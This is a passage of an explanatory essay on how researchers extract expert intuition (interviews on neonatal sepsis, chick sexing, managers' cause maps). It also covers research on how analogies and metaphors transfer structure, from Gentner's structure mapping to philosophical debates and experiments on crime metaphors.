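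### Why one expert is not enough

Interviewing several experts helps when they leave out different things. If three nurses each mention a random half of the relevant cues, together they should mention seven-eighths of them. But if some cues are so automatic that no nurse is aware of using them, even a hundred interviews may not reveal them.

Interviewing several experts can also reveal that they use one name for different things. A team that Militello trained at a children's hospital in Cincinnati used the critical decision method to study sepsis in older children as well as infants. They interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 incidents. One important cue was capillary refill, or how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses on it. The doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team listed what each one looked and felt for. A trainee who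 had learned from only one of these doctors might have thought there was only one way to assess it.

The hospital then built training simulations from the incidents. Staff wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice, because cold extremities suggest poor circulation, and started the scenarios earlier in the illness than usual, when the signs are easier to miss. This gave trainees experience noticing cues that a written list of symptoms would only have named.

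Some evidence suggests that people learn more from teaching based on such interviews. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45 per cent compared with teaching based on current methods of task analysis. That is a large gain, but learning more in a course does not guarantee that a doctor will recognise a sick child in practice.

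### Fifty-five million chicks

Occasionally, a skill that takes years to master depends largely on something an interviewer can write on one sheet of paper. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, but obvious differences such as the rooster's comb appear only after about a month. Professional chick sexers can sort 1,000 day-old chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

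The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at published pictures of chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without working out how to tell males from females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), the researchers watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. When they asked him to circle the important part of each picture, he circled a bump about the size of a pinhead, called the bead. The researchers noticed that it was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it was diagnostic. He didn't have to describe the pattern himself, only to point to it and recognise a correct description.

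The researchers then tested 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. Everyone classified 18 pictures as male or female. About half spent a minute reading an instruction sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for, then classified the pictures again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. Accuracy fell from 59.0 to 54.1 per cent among the 16 people who tried again without the sheet, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. Five professionals averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures.

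A minute of reading had not made the novices better than professionals at the actual job. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals never misclassified the most common types. With a live chick, the professionals could also adjust their finger pressure to see the bead's shape more clearly. The novices had not learned to hold a chick and expose the bead, which takes considerable skill.

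The rare types also explain why the professionals trained for so long. They estimated that they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in about two and a half months, but had needed between two and six years to reach their best. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 95 per cent accuracy would have owed the hatchery $8 for every thousand chicks, while one with 99.4 per cent accuracy, the professionals' average at their best, would have earned almost $8. None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram during training, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types would have saved them much of that time.

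The main pattern was easy to teach because it is a single difference in one place. It also looks the same from nearly every angle, since a convex surface rarely looks concave. People are much worse at judging differences of degree, such as how long or how sharply curved something is.

Patterns that depend on combinations of features are harder to learn. Biederman and Shiffrar illustrate this with drawings of seven tanks. A soldier can learn to identify the Warsaw Pact tanks from one sentence, because the rear of the turret is completely rounded. To pick out two of the NATO tanks, the M60 and the AMX30, he must look for either six wheels and a curved hatch cover, or five wheels and a straight one. People find such rules extraordinarily difficult to learn. The bowel disease is harder still, because the signs develop over hours and a nurse has to judge them against what is normal for that baby.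 She can learn what to watch for from written instructions, but she still needs to see many babies.

### Drawing what causes what

Managers often have to judge something they can't see or touch, such as whether a plan will work. Their knowledge consists largely of beliefs about what causes what, which researchers can draw as a cause map. The researchers interview a manager, list the factors she mentions, and draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. If she says that late deliveries make her team work nights and that working nights makes them miss deadlines, the map has three factors and two arrows.

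Fiol and Huff (1992), in *Maps for Managers*, use a 1977 study of the Utrecht Jazz Orchestra to explain how to read such a map. Factors with many arrows leading out are givens, such as the difficulty of a piece. Factors with arrows both in and out are means, such as rehearsal time. Factors with many arrows leading in are ends, such as the quality of the performance. The map also makes gaps easier to see. If it shows only rehearsal time leading to a good performance, someone will probably ask about the audience or the hall.

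Fiol and Huff borrow a distinction from Tolman, who studied rats in mazes. A strip map is a list of turns, like directions to a friend's house, and it stops working if a road is closed. A context map includes the surroundings, so a driver can find another way. An expert who explains only her usual procedure gives her colleagues a strip map. If she also explains why she takes each step, they have a better chance of adapting when something goes wrong.

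Clarke and Mackaness (2001), in *Management ‘Intuition’*, used maps to look for intuition in the decisions of senior executives at two British retailers. They compared three executives of different rank and role in one company, and added one from the other. The executives seemed to consider a wide range of information in little depth. They rationalised their decisions with personal experiences, types of case they knew, and surrogate indicators, which stand in for something harder to measure. A busy car park, for instance, might be taken as a sign that a shop will do well. The maps partly overlapped. Four maps are enough to suggest ideas for larger studies, which was the purpose, but too few to generalise about retail executives.

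The word "rationalised" also points to a difficulty with the method. An executive might choose a site because the street feels right, then give the interviewer a sensible account of customers and costs. The map would record her account accurately without showing what drove the choice. Cause maps are especially prone to this problem because the interviewer asks for causes, and people readily supply plausible ones. Fiol and Huff say they are less interested in maps as representations of thought than in maps that help with decisions. That is reasonable for a company that wants to improve its plans, but less helpful to a trainee who wants to learn what the executive saw in the street.

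### Checking cues against behaviour

The easiest checks test whether experts' accounts are consistent. Militello's 2026 review mentions people who described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. Other researchers ask more experts. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined interviews with a procedure for reaching consensus to design sepsis training for nursing students. But consistent accounts can still be wrong, because a person can repeat a mistaken explanation for years and a whole profession can learn the same one from a textbook.

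Watching people work provides more independent evidence. *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems* describes a neonatal unit where researchers interviewed staff about how they changed ventilator settings and watched them use the ventilators. An observer can see whether a nurse looks at the baby's chest before she touches the dial, but not what she concludes from it. With enough similar cases, researchers can also fit a statistical model to an expert's judgements and test whether the cues she named predict them.

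Simulations allow researchers to control which cues are present. Before the Cincinnati hospital adopted its sepsis scenarios for training, 18 doctors tried three each. They recognised sepsis in only 19 of the 54 simulations. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the experts may have had no advantage. The test also didn't measure the effect of training, because it compared experts with novices rather than trained doctors with untrained ones. The evidence that the training works comes mainly from senior doctors who believe that residents have improved, and from missed cases in units that had not received the training. Those units may have differed in other ways.

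Biederman and Shiffrar's check was more convincing because they compared mistakes. If the professionals rely on the bead's shape, novices who learn to use it should start to find the same pictures difficult. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture was only 0.21 before the novices read the sheet, and 0.82 afterwards. The professionals may also have used other cues, and they said they also matched chicks to types they knew. But all five mistook one female for a male in a photograph where the camera angle makes her concave bead look convex, which is the mistake we would expect from people relying on its shape.

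## How a metaphor carries structure from a familiar domain to a new one

When a manager says that a project is running on fumes, her colleagues have to decide which facts about cars matter, because she hasn't given them a list of cues. They see at once that the fuel tank is relevant and the headlights and number plate are not.

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposes that people match relations in the source (she calls it the base) to relations in the target, then carry further relations across. The comparison "a battery is like a reservoir" works because both store energy and release it to power something else. Gentner points out that both also tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't support the comparison, so people can't be understanding it by counting similarities.

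### Objects, attributes and relations

The theory begins by dividing what a person knows about each domain into objects, attributes and relations. The sun and a planet are objects. An attribute describes a single object, such as the sun being yellow, while a relation connects two or more, such as the planet revolving around the sun. A higher-order relation connects other relations. In Gentner's notation, the fact that the sun's pull keeps the planet in orbit looks like this:

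CAUSE [ATTRACTS (sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND (planet, sun)]

Suppose a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system. A student pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons, then replaces each object with its partner, so "the planets revolve around the sun" becomes "the electrons revolve around the nucleus." She tries to keep the relations between objects but drops their attributes, so she doesn't expect the nucleus to be yellow. Each object can have only one partner, and if she matches "revolves around" across the two domains, she must also match the things that revolve.

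This still leaves too many relations. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but people carry only the difference in mass over to the atom. Gentner attributes this to systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit all depend on one another. If a planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature isn't part of this system, so people don't carry it over.

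The last step produces new ideas. If a relation in the source belongs to the matched system but has no counterpart yet in the target, the student can carry it across as a guess. Even if she has never heard whether the nucleus or the electron is heavier, she can now guess that the nucleus is. She is right, but the matching alone doesn't guarantee it, so she would need to check the guess against what physicists know about atoms.

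In *The Career of Metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner describe a computer program that works in roughly this way. It first matches every identical relation it can find, even where the matches contradict one another. It then groups the matches into consistent clusters, merges the largest clusters into one or a few overall interpretations, and only then transfers anything from the familiar domain to the new one. The theory is precise enough to run as a program, but someone has to describe each domain for it, and that description already determines much of what can match.

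Gentner also found some evidence for this in people. When she asked participants to explain comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, but not when they described the objects by themselves. They also rated a comparison as more apt when they had found more relations in it. Some metaphors, however, rest on a single attribute, such as "She's a giraffe", which just means that she is tall.

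### Electricity as flowing water

Teachers often explain electric circuits by comparing them to plumbing. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, set out the matches:

| | Flowing water | Electric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Reservoir or pump | Battery |
| | Pipe | Wire |
| | Narrow section of pipe | Resistor |
| Quantities | Pressure difference | Voltage |
| | Rate of flow | Current |
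| | Narrowness | Resistance |
| Relations | More pressure, more flow | More voltage, more current |
| | More narrowness, less flow | More resistance, less current |
| Left behind | Wet, transparent, cold to the touch | |

The two relations together correspond to Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current, V the voltage and R the resistance. The analogy also helps beginners separate current from voltage, since many of them merge the two into a vague idea of electrical strength. Current is how much flows past a point each second, and voltage is how hard something pushes it.

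Someone who knows about reservoirs can use them to work out how two batteries behave in a circuit. Water pressure depends on the height of the water. Stacking two reservoirs doubles the height, which doubles the pressure and the flow. Two reservoirs side by side hold more water at the same height, so the flow stays the same but lasts longer. Batteries behave the same way. If one 6-volt battery drives 2 amperes through a 3-ohm resistor, two batteries in a row (in series) drive 12/3 = 4 amperes, while two side by side (in parallel) still drive 6/3 = 2 amperes.

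Other inferences fail. Cutting the wire in a simple circuit stops the current everywhere, but the comparison with a cut water pipe predicts that electricity will leak out. Systematicity doesn't prevent this error, because "a hole makes the water flow out" is the kind of causal relation that people prefer to carry across. Gentner uses a punctured vessel of water to explain how a house loses heat, and there the same inference is correct. Only knowledge of the target can show whether the inference holds.

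An inference can also fail because the person misunderstands the source. Science-Education-Research's *Current only slows down at the resistor* includes an interview with Amy, a school pupil who had learned the water analogy in class. She reasoned that water has to slow down where a pipe narrows and concluded that current slows down at the resistor. But in a closed loop of full pipe, the same amount of water passes every point each second, so it moves faster through the narrow part. Amy matched the pipe to the circuit correctly, so a correct picture of water would have given her a correct picture of current.

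### Water thinkers and crowd thinkers

People may say that current "flows" only because that is the usual word. Gentner and Gentner tested whether people actually reason from the comparison with water by looking for errors that one analogy should cause and another should prevent. People also often think of electricity as a crowd moving through passages, in which a resistor is a narrow gate.

Picturing current as a crowd makes resistors easier to understand. Two gates in a row hold people up more than one gate does, but two gates side by side let twice as many through. With the same 6-volt battery, two 3-ohm resistors in series reduce the current from 2 amperes to 1, while two in parallel raise it to 4. People who picture current as water tend to see two obstacles and expect less current in both cases. This is again a mistake about water, since two narrow pipes side by side would let more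 through than one. One participant who made this mistake quickly got the right answer after imagining a crowd at the experimenter's suggestion. But it is hard to find anything in a crowd that behaves like two batteries.

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics compared four circuits with a simple one: two batteries in series, two in parallel, two resistors in series and two in parallel. Afterwards they described how they had pictured electricity. Seven had pictured a fluid throughout and also understood how reservoirs behave, while eight had pictured moving objects throughout. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. A general difference in ability could not produce this pattern, because each group did better on a different type of circuit.

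The result is fragile, though. It leaves out 21 of the 36 students, mostly because they did not stick to one picture. Gentner and Gentner report the difference as significant at the 5 per cent level, but their test statistic is 4.53, below the usual cut-off of 4.67 for groups of this size. *Generative Analogies as Mental Models* (Gentner, 1981), which seems to be an earlier account of the same experiment, counts nine water thinkers and seven crowd thinkers. With groups this small, moving one or two people could change the outcome. The students also named their picture only after solving the problems, and such reports are not always reliable.

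The second experiment avoided that last problem by teaching people an analogy. Eighteen students each read a page that explained circuits in terms of water from a reservoir, water from a pump, or a crowd of mice racing to shouts of encouragement from a loudspeaker. Gentner and Gentner predicted that the mouse analogy would help with parallel resistors and the reservoir analogy with parallel batteries.

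| Share of answers | Mice (7 people) | Pump (6) | Reservoir (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current is at least as great as with one | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current is greater than with one (marked on a scale) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same as with one | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is the same as with one (marked on a scale) | 86% | 33% | 20% |

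The results fit the first prediction fairly well. The mice group's lead in the top row was significant, but that row counts "equal" as a success when the right answer is "greater". The mice group also led in the stricter second row, but not significantly. The second prediction failed. The reservoir group did no better than the others on parallel batteries, and on the scale the mice group unexpectedly did significantly better than both water groups.

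Gentner and Gentner then looked at how well people understood the sources. The three groups got between 32 and 42 per cent right when asked about the flow of water or mice in the corresponding arrangements, about what they would have got by choosing at random between "greater", "equal" and "less". People who don't know that stacked reservoirs double the pressure can't use that fact to understand batteries. This is a reasonable explanation for the failed prediction, but it came after the result and doesn't explain why the mice helped with batteries. A better test would be to teach people about reservoirs first and see whether their answers about batteries improve.

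When an expert explains something with a metaphor, the listener's knowledge of the source matters as much as the expert's own. A doctor who compares the heart to a pump may know a lot about pumps, but if her patient wrongly believes that a pump sucks rather than pushes, he will believe the same about the heart.

### The fortress and the tumour

The researchers gave the students in the second experiment their source, but people facing a new problem usually have to think of one themselves, which is much harder. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied this with a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker had used decades earlier. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Strong rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use rays to destroy the tumour and spare the healthy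 tissue?

The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Few people think of it. Before trying the puzzle, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress at the centre of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them have mines that small groups can pass safely and a large force would set off. The general divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road, and they arrive together.

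The general corresponds to the doctor, the army to the rays and the fortress to the tumour. The match is imperfect, since the mines threaten the general's own army, whereas the rays themselves harm the patient. The puzzle also doesn't mention that there are many paths to the tumour, so people have to carry this over from the story. Several participants said they got the idea from the phrase describing the roads as "like spokes on a wheel". In this case the guess works, because real radiotherapy similarly rotates the source of the rays around the patient.

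In several experiments, Gick and Holyoak varied whether people had read the story and whether they received a hint that an earlier story might help. The hint did not explain how.

| What people received | Share who suggested converging rays |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The fortress story only, no hint | 41% of 17 |
| The fortress story to reread, with a hint | 76% of 47 |
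| The fortress story and two unrelated ones, from memory, with a hint | 92% of 12 |

The second and last rows come from the same experiment and make the fairest comparison. Both groups had studied the three stories and written them out from memory, and they remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The people without a hint could therefore presumably have used the story, but most never thought of it. In the third row's experiment, another 35 per cent found the solution once the researchers told them to use the story. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the basic experiment and also found that a hint helped significantly.

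These experiments may underestimate how well people recall relevant earlier cases at work. Participants believed the stories belonged to a separate memory test, so they had little reason to think of them while solving a medical puzzle. A fire officer at a fire, however, knows that earlier fires are relevant.

In another version of the story, the general also sends small groups down all the roads, but he does so because a dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see. With a hint, only 49 per cent of people who read this version solved the puzzle, compared with 76 per cent of those who read about the attack. Knowing why the general divided his army seems to have helped people see that the doctor should divide the rays.

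A useful source can also narrow people's thinking. Participants who had read about the attack proposed 1.2 other solutions on average, while those with no story proposed 2.1. More than a quarter of those without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2 per cent of those who had read about the attack did. They may have stopped looking once they had an answer that seemed good, which would be sensible if the answer was in fact good.

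### What a story brings to mind

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) looked more closely at what people are reminded of. Thirty students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. Karla realises that he wants feathers for his arrows and gives him some, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any of the old ones that came to mind.

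Each student read one of three new stories related to Karla's, all containing much the same events. In one, a country called Zerdia survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells computers to its attacker and receives a promise of peace. This story has the same chain of causes as Karla's but no birds or hunters. In another, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, and he then shoots her with an arrow that carries her own feathers. The characters are similar to those in Karla's story, but the chain of causes is different. The third story has neither similar characters nor the same chain of causes.

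| | Same plot, different characters | Similar characters, different plot | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old story came to mind | 44% | 78% | 25% |
| Soundness of the match, from 1 to 5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Stories with similar characters most often reminded the students of earlier ones. But when they later judged how well they could draw conclusions about one story from the other, they rated pairs with the same plot higher, and similar characters barely raised their ratings. So the matches that came to mind most easily were often ones they considered poor. The instructions had warned them against superficial resemblances, which may have influenced the ratings, but the pattern held in later experiments with more neutral wording. In a further study, people could use the plot to pick the right old story from several, so they had not just forgotten the plots.

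The shared plot still helped, raising the proportion of remindings from 25 to 44 per cent. Gentner and colleagues therefore propose that retrieval has two stages. A quick, rough search finds many memories that share features with the present situation, and a slower comparison of structure then selects among them. An analogy from a distant field will often fail the first stage, even though it would easily pass the second.

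Relying on surface likeness is probably a good habit within one field, because things that look alike there often work the same way. A baby who looks like an earlier baby with sepsis may well have it too. The habit becomes a problem when the most useful source looks nothing like the target, as with a fortress and a tumour.

Experience seems to help people reject bad matches more than it helps them avoid them. Gentner and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Laura Novick in which expert and novice mathematicians both often began by recalling problems that only looked similar, but the experts dropped them sooner. They also cite Mark Keane's argument that experiments like these may underestimate people, since participants may not know the subject well enough to recognise a good analogy.

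Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists three conclusions from this period: a well-understood earlier case can greatly improve insight into a new one, people often fail to think of such cases, and surface features tend to determine which ones they do think of. She adds that other researchers later disputed these claims. The last two conclusions are the most likely to depend on the setting, since students reading unrelated stories in a laboratory have little in common with professionals remembering their own cases.

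### Comparing two cases

The best-established way to help people apply a structure to new problems, according to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), is to have them compare two examples while they are learning. Suppose someone reads about the fortress and also about firefighters who surround a blaze with many small hoses because no single hose is powerful enough. By asking what the two have in common, she can set aside the details of armies and water and see that several weak forces can meet at a point where one strong force can't be used. Psychologists call this general outline a schema. Because it isn't tied to soldiers, she is more likely to think of it when she reads about a tumour. According to the encyclopedia entry, people are also more likely to keep such an outline if they have a name for it.

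Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, tested this with people learning to negotiate. Those who compared two cases did markedly better afterwards than those who studied two cases separately. When people got more help with the comparison, more of them used what they had learned. So learners need to compare cases as well as read them, and teachers who hand out one case a week may be wasting much of the cases' value.

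Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) asked people to write down what two stories had in common. Those who described the shared structure better were more likely to apply it to a new problem. This fits the explanation, but people who are good at describing structures may be good at solving problems anyway. The negotiation study is better evidence that comparison itself helps, because its researchers decided who would compare the cases.

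The same method could help an experienced nurse teach a junior colleague. A colleague who hears about one sick baby may remember a boy with a particular rash. But if the nurse describes two babies who looked quite different and asks what was happening in both, the colleague is more likely to notice that each had stopped responding to things that normally woke it.

### From fresh comparison to stored category

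A source that people use repeatedly may become a general category. Bowdle and Gentner call this the career of metaphor, an idea they developed to settle a disagreement about how people understand sentences such as "My job is a jail".

Finding what two things have in common doesn't fully explain how a listener understands a metaphor, although that view goes back at least to Aristotle. Dew and a veil both cover things, but they are also both silent, and comparing them doesn't explain why "Dew is a veil" is about covering rather than silence. A comparison should also work equally well in either direction, yet "A veil is dew" makes no sense. And a list of shared features can't explain how we learn something new from a metaphor.

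In 1990, Sam Glucksberg and Boaz Keysar proposed the rival view that people understand metaphors as categories from the start. *Metaphor*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that a jail is a good example of a broader category of unpleasant places that confine people, and the sentence puts the job into that category. This explains why the metaphor can't be reversed, just as "A mallet is a tool" can't. It also explains how the listener learns something new, because whatever is true of the category should be true of the job.

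Bowdle and Gentner object that the category often depends on the target. "A child is a snowflake" means that every child is unique, but "Youth is a snowflake" means that youth doesn't last, so the word "snowflake" can't suggest the right category by itself. Glucksberg and his colleagues had already recognised this problem, and proposed in 1997 that the listener uses the target to work out which kinds of category to consider. Bowdle and Gentner think this asks too much, because the listener would have to keep several categories in mind, such as things that are unique, brief, delicate, white or wintry, then discard all but one. The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because English sentences usually put the target first, and a listener who has already heard "youth" can ignore "white" from the beginning.

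On one account, people understand a fresh metaphor by structure mapping: they match relations in the source with relations in the target, then carry further relations from the source to the target. If they repeatedly see the same source used in similar comparisons, they gradually store the common structure as a second meaning of the word. "Jail" then means both a building and any situation that confines people, and listeners can place a new target in the second category without thinking about cells or guards.

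The two routes should show up in how people speak, since people use "X is like Y" to compare things and "X is Y" to put something into a category. Bowdle and Gentner report three experiments in which people's wording reflected a shift from comparison to category as metaphors became more conventional. This supports their account, but the comparisons that become conventional are probably the most fitting ones. If a fitting source suggests a clear category immediately, as the rival view holds, people might prefer "is" because the metaphor fits well rather than because it is conventional. Researchers can separate the two explanations by taking comparisons that people find equally fitting and repeating only some of them.

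If the career account is right, experts have to choose between speed and detail when they use a metaphor. Most English speakers have heard "running on fumes" many times, and probably take it to mean "nearly exhausted" without picturing a car. The manager's colleagues will understand her quickly, but they may not infer that the project could look healthy until the moment it stops. She would be more likely to get that across with a comparison that is new to them, or by asking them what a driver notices just before the tank runs dry.

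## What a metaphor conveys and how it misleads

Suppose a fire officer and a new recruit are standing outside a closed-up house. The recruit sees hardly any flames and thinks the fire is almost out. The officer tells him, "This fire is holding its breath." A fire in a closed room can use up most of the oxygen, and the flames then die down while the room stays hot and fills with unburnt gases. If someone opens the door, air rushes in and the gases can explode, which firefighters call a backdraft. The recruit may never have heard of this, but by structure mapping he can work out that the quiet won't last. Philosophers disagree about whether the officer has told him anything and, if so, whether she could have said it in plain words.

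### Does a metaphor state anything?

The philosopher Max Black thought that a metaphor has a content of its own, which plain words never quite capture. *What Metaphors Mean* (Davidson, 1978) discusses his example, "Man is a wolf". In Black's account, listeners apply common beliefs about wolves to human beings, which draws attention to our fierceness and hunting and away from our fondness for music. Black thought the metaphor also makes wolves seem a little more human.

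On Black's view, the recruit uses what he knows about holding one's breath to organise what he sees. He understands that the fire still needs air and is about to gasp. The fire also affects which of his beliefs about breath-holding he uses, so he thinks of a swimmer about to burst to the surface rather than a child trying to cure hiccups. If the officer explained backdrafts literally instead, Black thought, he would say too much and put the emphasis in the wrong places.

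Donald Davidson thought this was a mistake. In his view, a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. The officer's sentence is false, since fires don't breathe. Because it is obviously false, the recruit doesn't take it as a report and looks for another point. The officer has used it to make him notice something, as she might have done by pointing. Davidson compares this with lying, which also depends on how people use words and not on what the words mean. A woman who believes in witches can say "She's a witch" about her neighbour as a metaphor or as a lie, and the sentence means the same both times.

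Davidson's case rests partly on what happens when metaphors die. The word "mouth" presumably did not always apply literally to bottles. When it was still a metaphor, it made people notice a likeness between a bottle's opening and an animal's. Now that it applies literally, there is nothing left to notice. So if a metaphor worked by giving a word a wider meaning, it would be dead from the start. And if a living metaphor had a hidden second meaning, we would expect the dead one to keep it. But "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry, whereas when the metaphor was new, people would have pictured smoke coming out of his ears.

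Davidson also finds a tension in Black's claim that a metaphor has a content that plain words can't fully express, since expressing content is what plain words are for. His solution is that there is nothing to paraphrase. What a metaphor makes us notice has no clear limit, and much of it isn't a fact. If someone shows you the well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit and says "It's a rabbit", you see it as a rabbit. Seeing it as a rabbit is different from learning that it can be seen that way, which you could learn without looking at the drawing.

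Davidson's theory fits part of the recruit's experience outside the house. After the officer's remark, he sees the smoke at the edge of the door differently, and no list of facts quite describes the change. The theory fits less well with his decision to leave the door shut. He takes the remark as a warning, and if the fire turns out to be dead, he will think the officer was wrong. Davidson grants that calling someone a pig can be an assertion, but on his theory the speaker could only be asserting that the man is literally a pig, which neither speaker nor listener believes.

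In *Metaphor and That Certain ‘Je Ne Sais Quoi’*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp takes a position between two extremes that philosophers tend towards. Admirers of metaphor think it differs in kind from literal speech, while others assume that any real content must have a literal paraphrase, which makes metaphor dispensable. Camp agrees that when Romeo calls Juliet the sun, he offers a perspective in which her beauty and uniqueness take on new significance. But she thinks speakers can also use metaphors to make claims. Another firefighter could answer the officer, "No, it isn't. It's out." He would be disputing the officer's claim about the state of the fire, not whether fires have lungs. Davidson himself later seems to have moved towards the view that a speaker can mean something by a metaphor beyond its literal words.

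Camp's position seems the most useful for people trying to share a judgement. The officer has claimed that opening the door could cause an explosion, which she could have said literally. She has also given the recruit a way of looking at the house, which may help him spot smoke that puffs out through a gap and gets sucked back in. Her colleagues can check the claim, but the way of looking isn't true or false, so they can only find out whether it helps. An interviewer who hears such a metaphor should therefore ask both what the expert expects to happen and where to look.

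### When there are no plain words

In 1975 the psychologist Andrew Ortony gave three reasons why people may need metaphors, not just enjoy them. He and Fainsilber restate them in *The Role of Metaphors in Descriptions of Emotions*. First, metaphors are compact. Experience is continuous but words are separate, so someone speaking literally has to divide an experience into parts that have names, while a metaphor can convey much of it at once. Second, metaphors are vivid because they convey whole chunks of experience. Third, they may let people express things that literal language can't.

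The last reason is the most relevant to expert intuition. A nurse may have no word for how a sick baby lies in his cot. If she says he looks "like a doll someone put down", she has at least told her colleague what kind of stillness to look for.

Ortony and Lynn Fainsilber tested the idea on emotions, which are easy to label but hard to describe. They asked people to describe either how they had felt or what they had done when they experienced emotions such as pride, relief, fear and shame. Metaphors made up 17 per cent of the distinct ideas in descriptions of feelings but only 4 per cent in descriptions of actions, which anyone can observe. People also used more metaphors for intense feelings (about 20 per cent) than for mild ones (15 per cent). One participant said it felt as if "a storm was brewing inside", which conveys more than the word "resentment" does.

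The experiment shows that people use metaphors more where literal descriptions are hard to find, but Ortony and Fainsilber acknowledge that it doesn't show people have to use them. Stock metaphors outnumbered new ones by eight to one, so part of the difference may be that English has many ready-made phrases for feelings. The experiment also didn't test whether metaphors helped listeners understand the feelings better.

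A pattern that people can't yet express may also get a name later. Littlemore notes in *Functions of and variation in metaphor use in educational contexts* that people use metaphors to fill gaps in terminology. If a fire crew agreed to call smoke that puffs out and back "breathing", they would probably soon use the word without thinking of lungs, just as we talk about the mouth of a bottle. The pattern would then have a literal name, but the crew would still have to learn what it looks like, since the name is of little use to someone who has never seen the smoke.

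### Is abstract thought built on metaphors?

In their 1980 book *Metaphors We Live By*, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people understand most abstract things through metaphors that come from bodily experience. We say that prices rise, for example, because we have seen the level go up when someone adds water to a glass or books to a pile. People also understand life as a journey. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* explains that they treat choices as branching paths, difficulties as obstacles and progress as forward movement. Lakoff (1993) complains that earlier scholars defined metaphor as a novel or poetic use of words, and so never asked whether everyday speech and thought depend on it.

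Most of the evidence comes from the way everyday phrases form systems. People who talk about a career as a journey can say they are stuck, have lost their way or have reached a crossroads, and a listener will immediately understand a new phrase such as "I think I missed my exit". This would be surprising if each phrase were a separate idiom.

Patterns in language don't prove patterns in thought. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, point out that claims about metaphor in thought rest largely on analyses of language. If our only evidence that people think of life as a journey is that they talk about it that way, we can't then say they talk that way because they think that way. People say that the sun rises even though they know that the earth turns. Some phrases may be left over from comparisons that earlier speakers made but nobody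 makes now.

Better evidence has to come from experiments rather than phrases. In 2002 Lera Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar asked people which day a Wednesday meeting would be on if it had been moved "forward" two days. Both Monday and Friday are reasonable answers. At an airport, people who had just flown in said Friday more often than people who were waiting to meet someone, as if their own movement through space had affected how they thought about time. Some similar results have not been replicated. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that holding a cup of hot coffee made people judge a stranger as warmer, but Christopher Chabris and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the study with more people.

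Even the airport result shows only that space can affect how people think about time, not that they need space to think about time. Gentner and Gentner's experiments with water and crowds point to the more modest view that a metaphor sometimes guides reasoning about a subject people don't know well.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes the best-known test of whether metaphors change people's decisions. In the test, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city, Addison, then suggested what the city should do. For half of them, the report described crime as a "wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. For the others, it described crime as a "virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

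Paul Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. These people wanted to hunt down the beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students' suggestions about crime differed in the same direction. Of those who read about crime as a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about it as a virus. The rest mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. The difference is about 0.17 on Cohen's w, a standard measure of effect size on which 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

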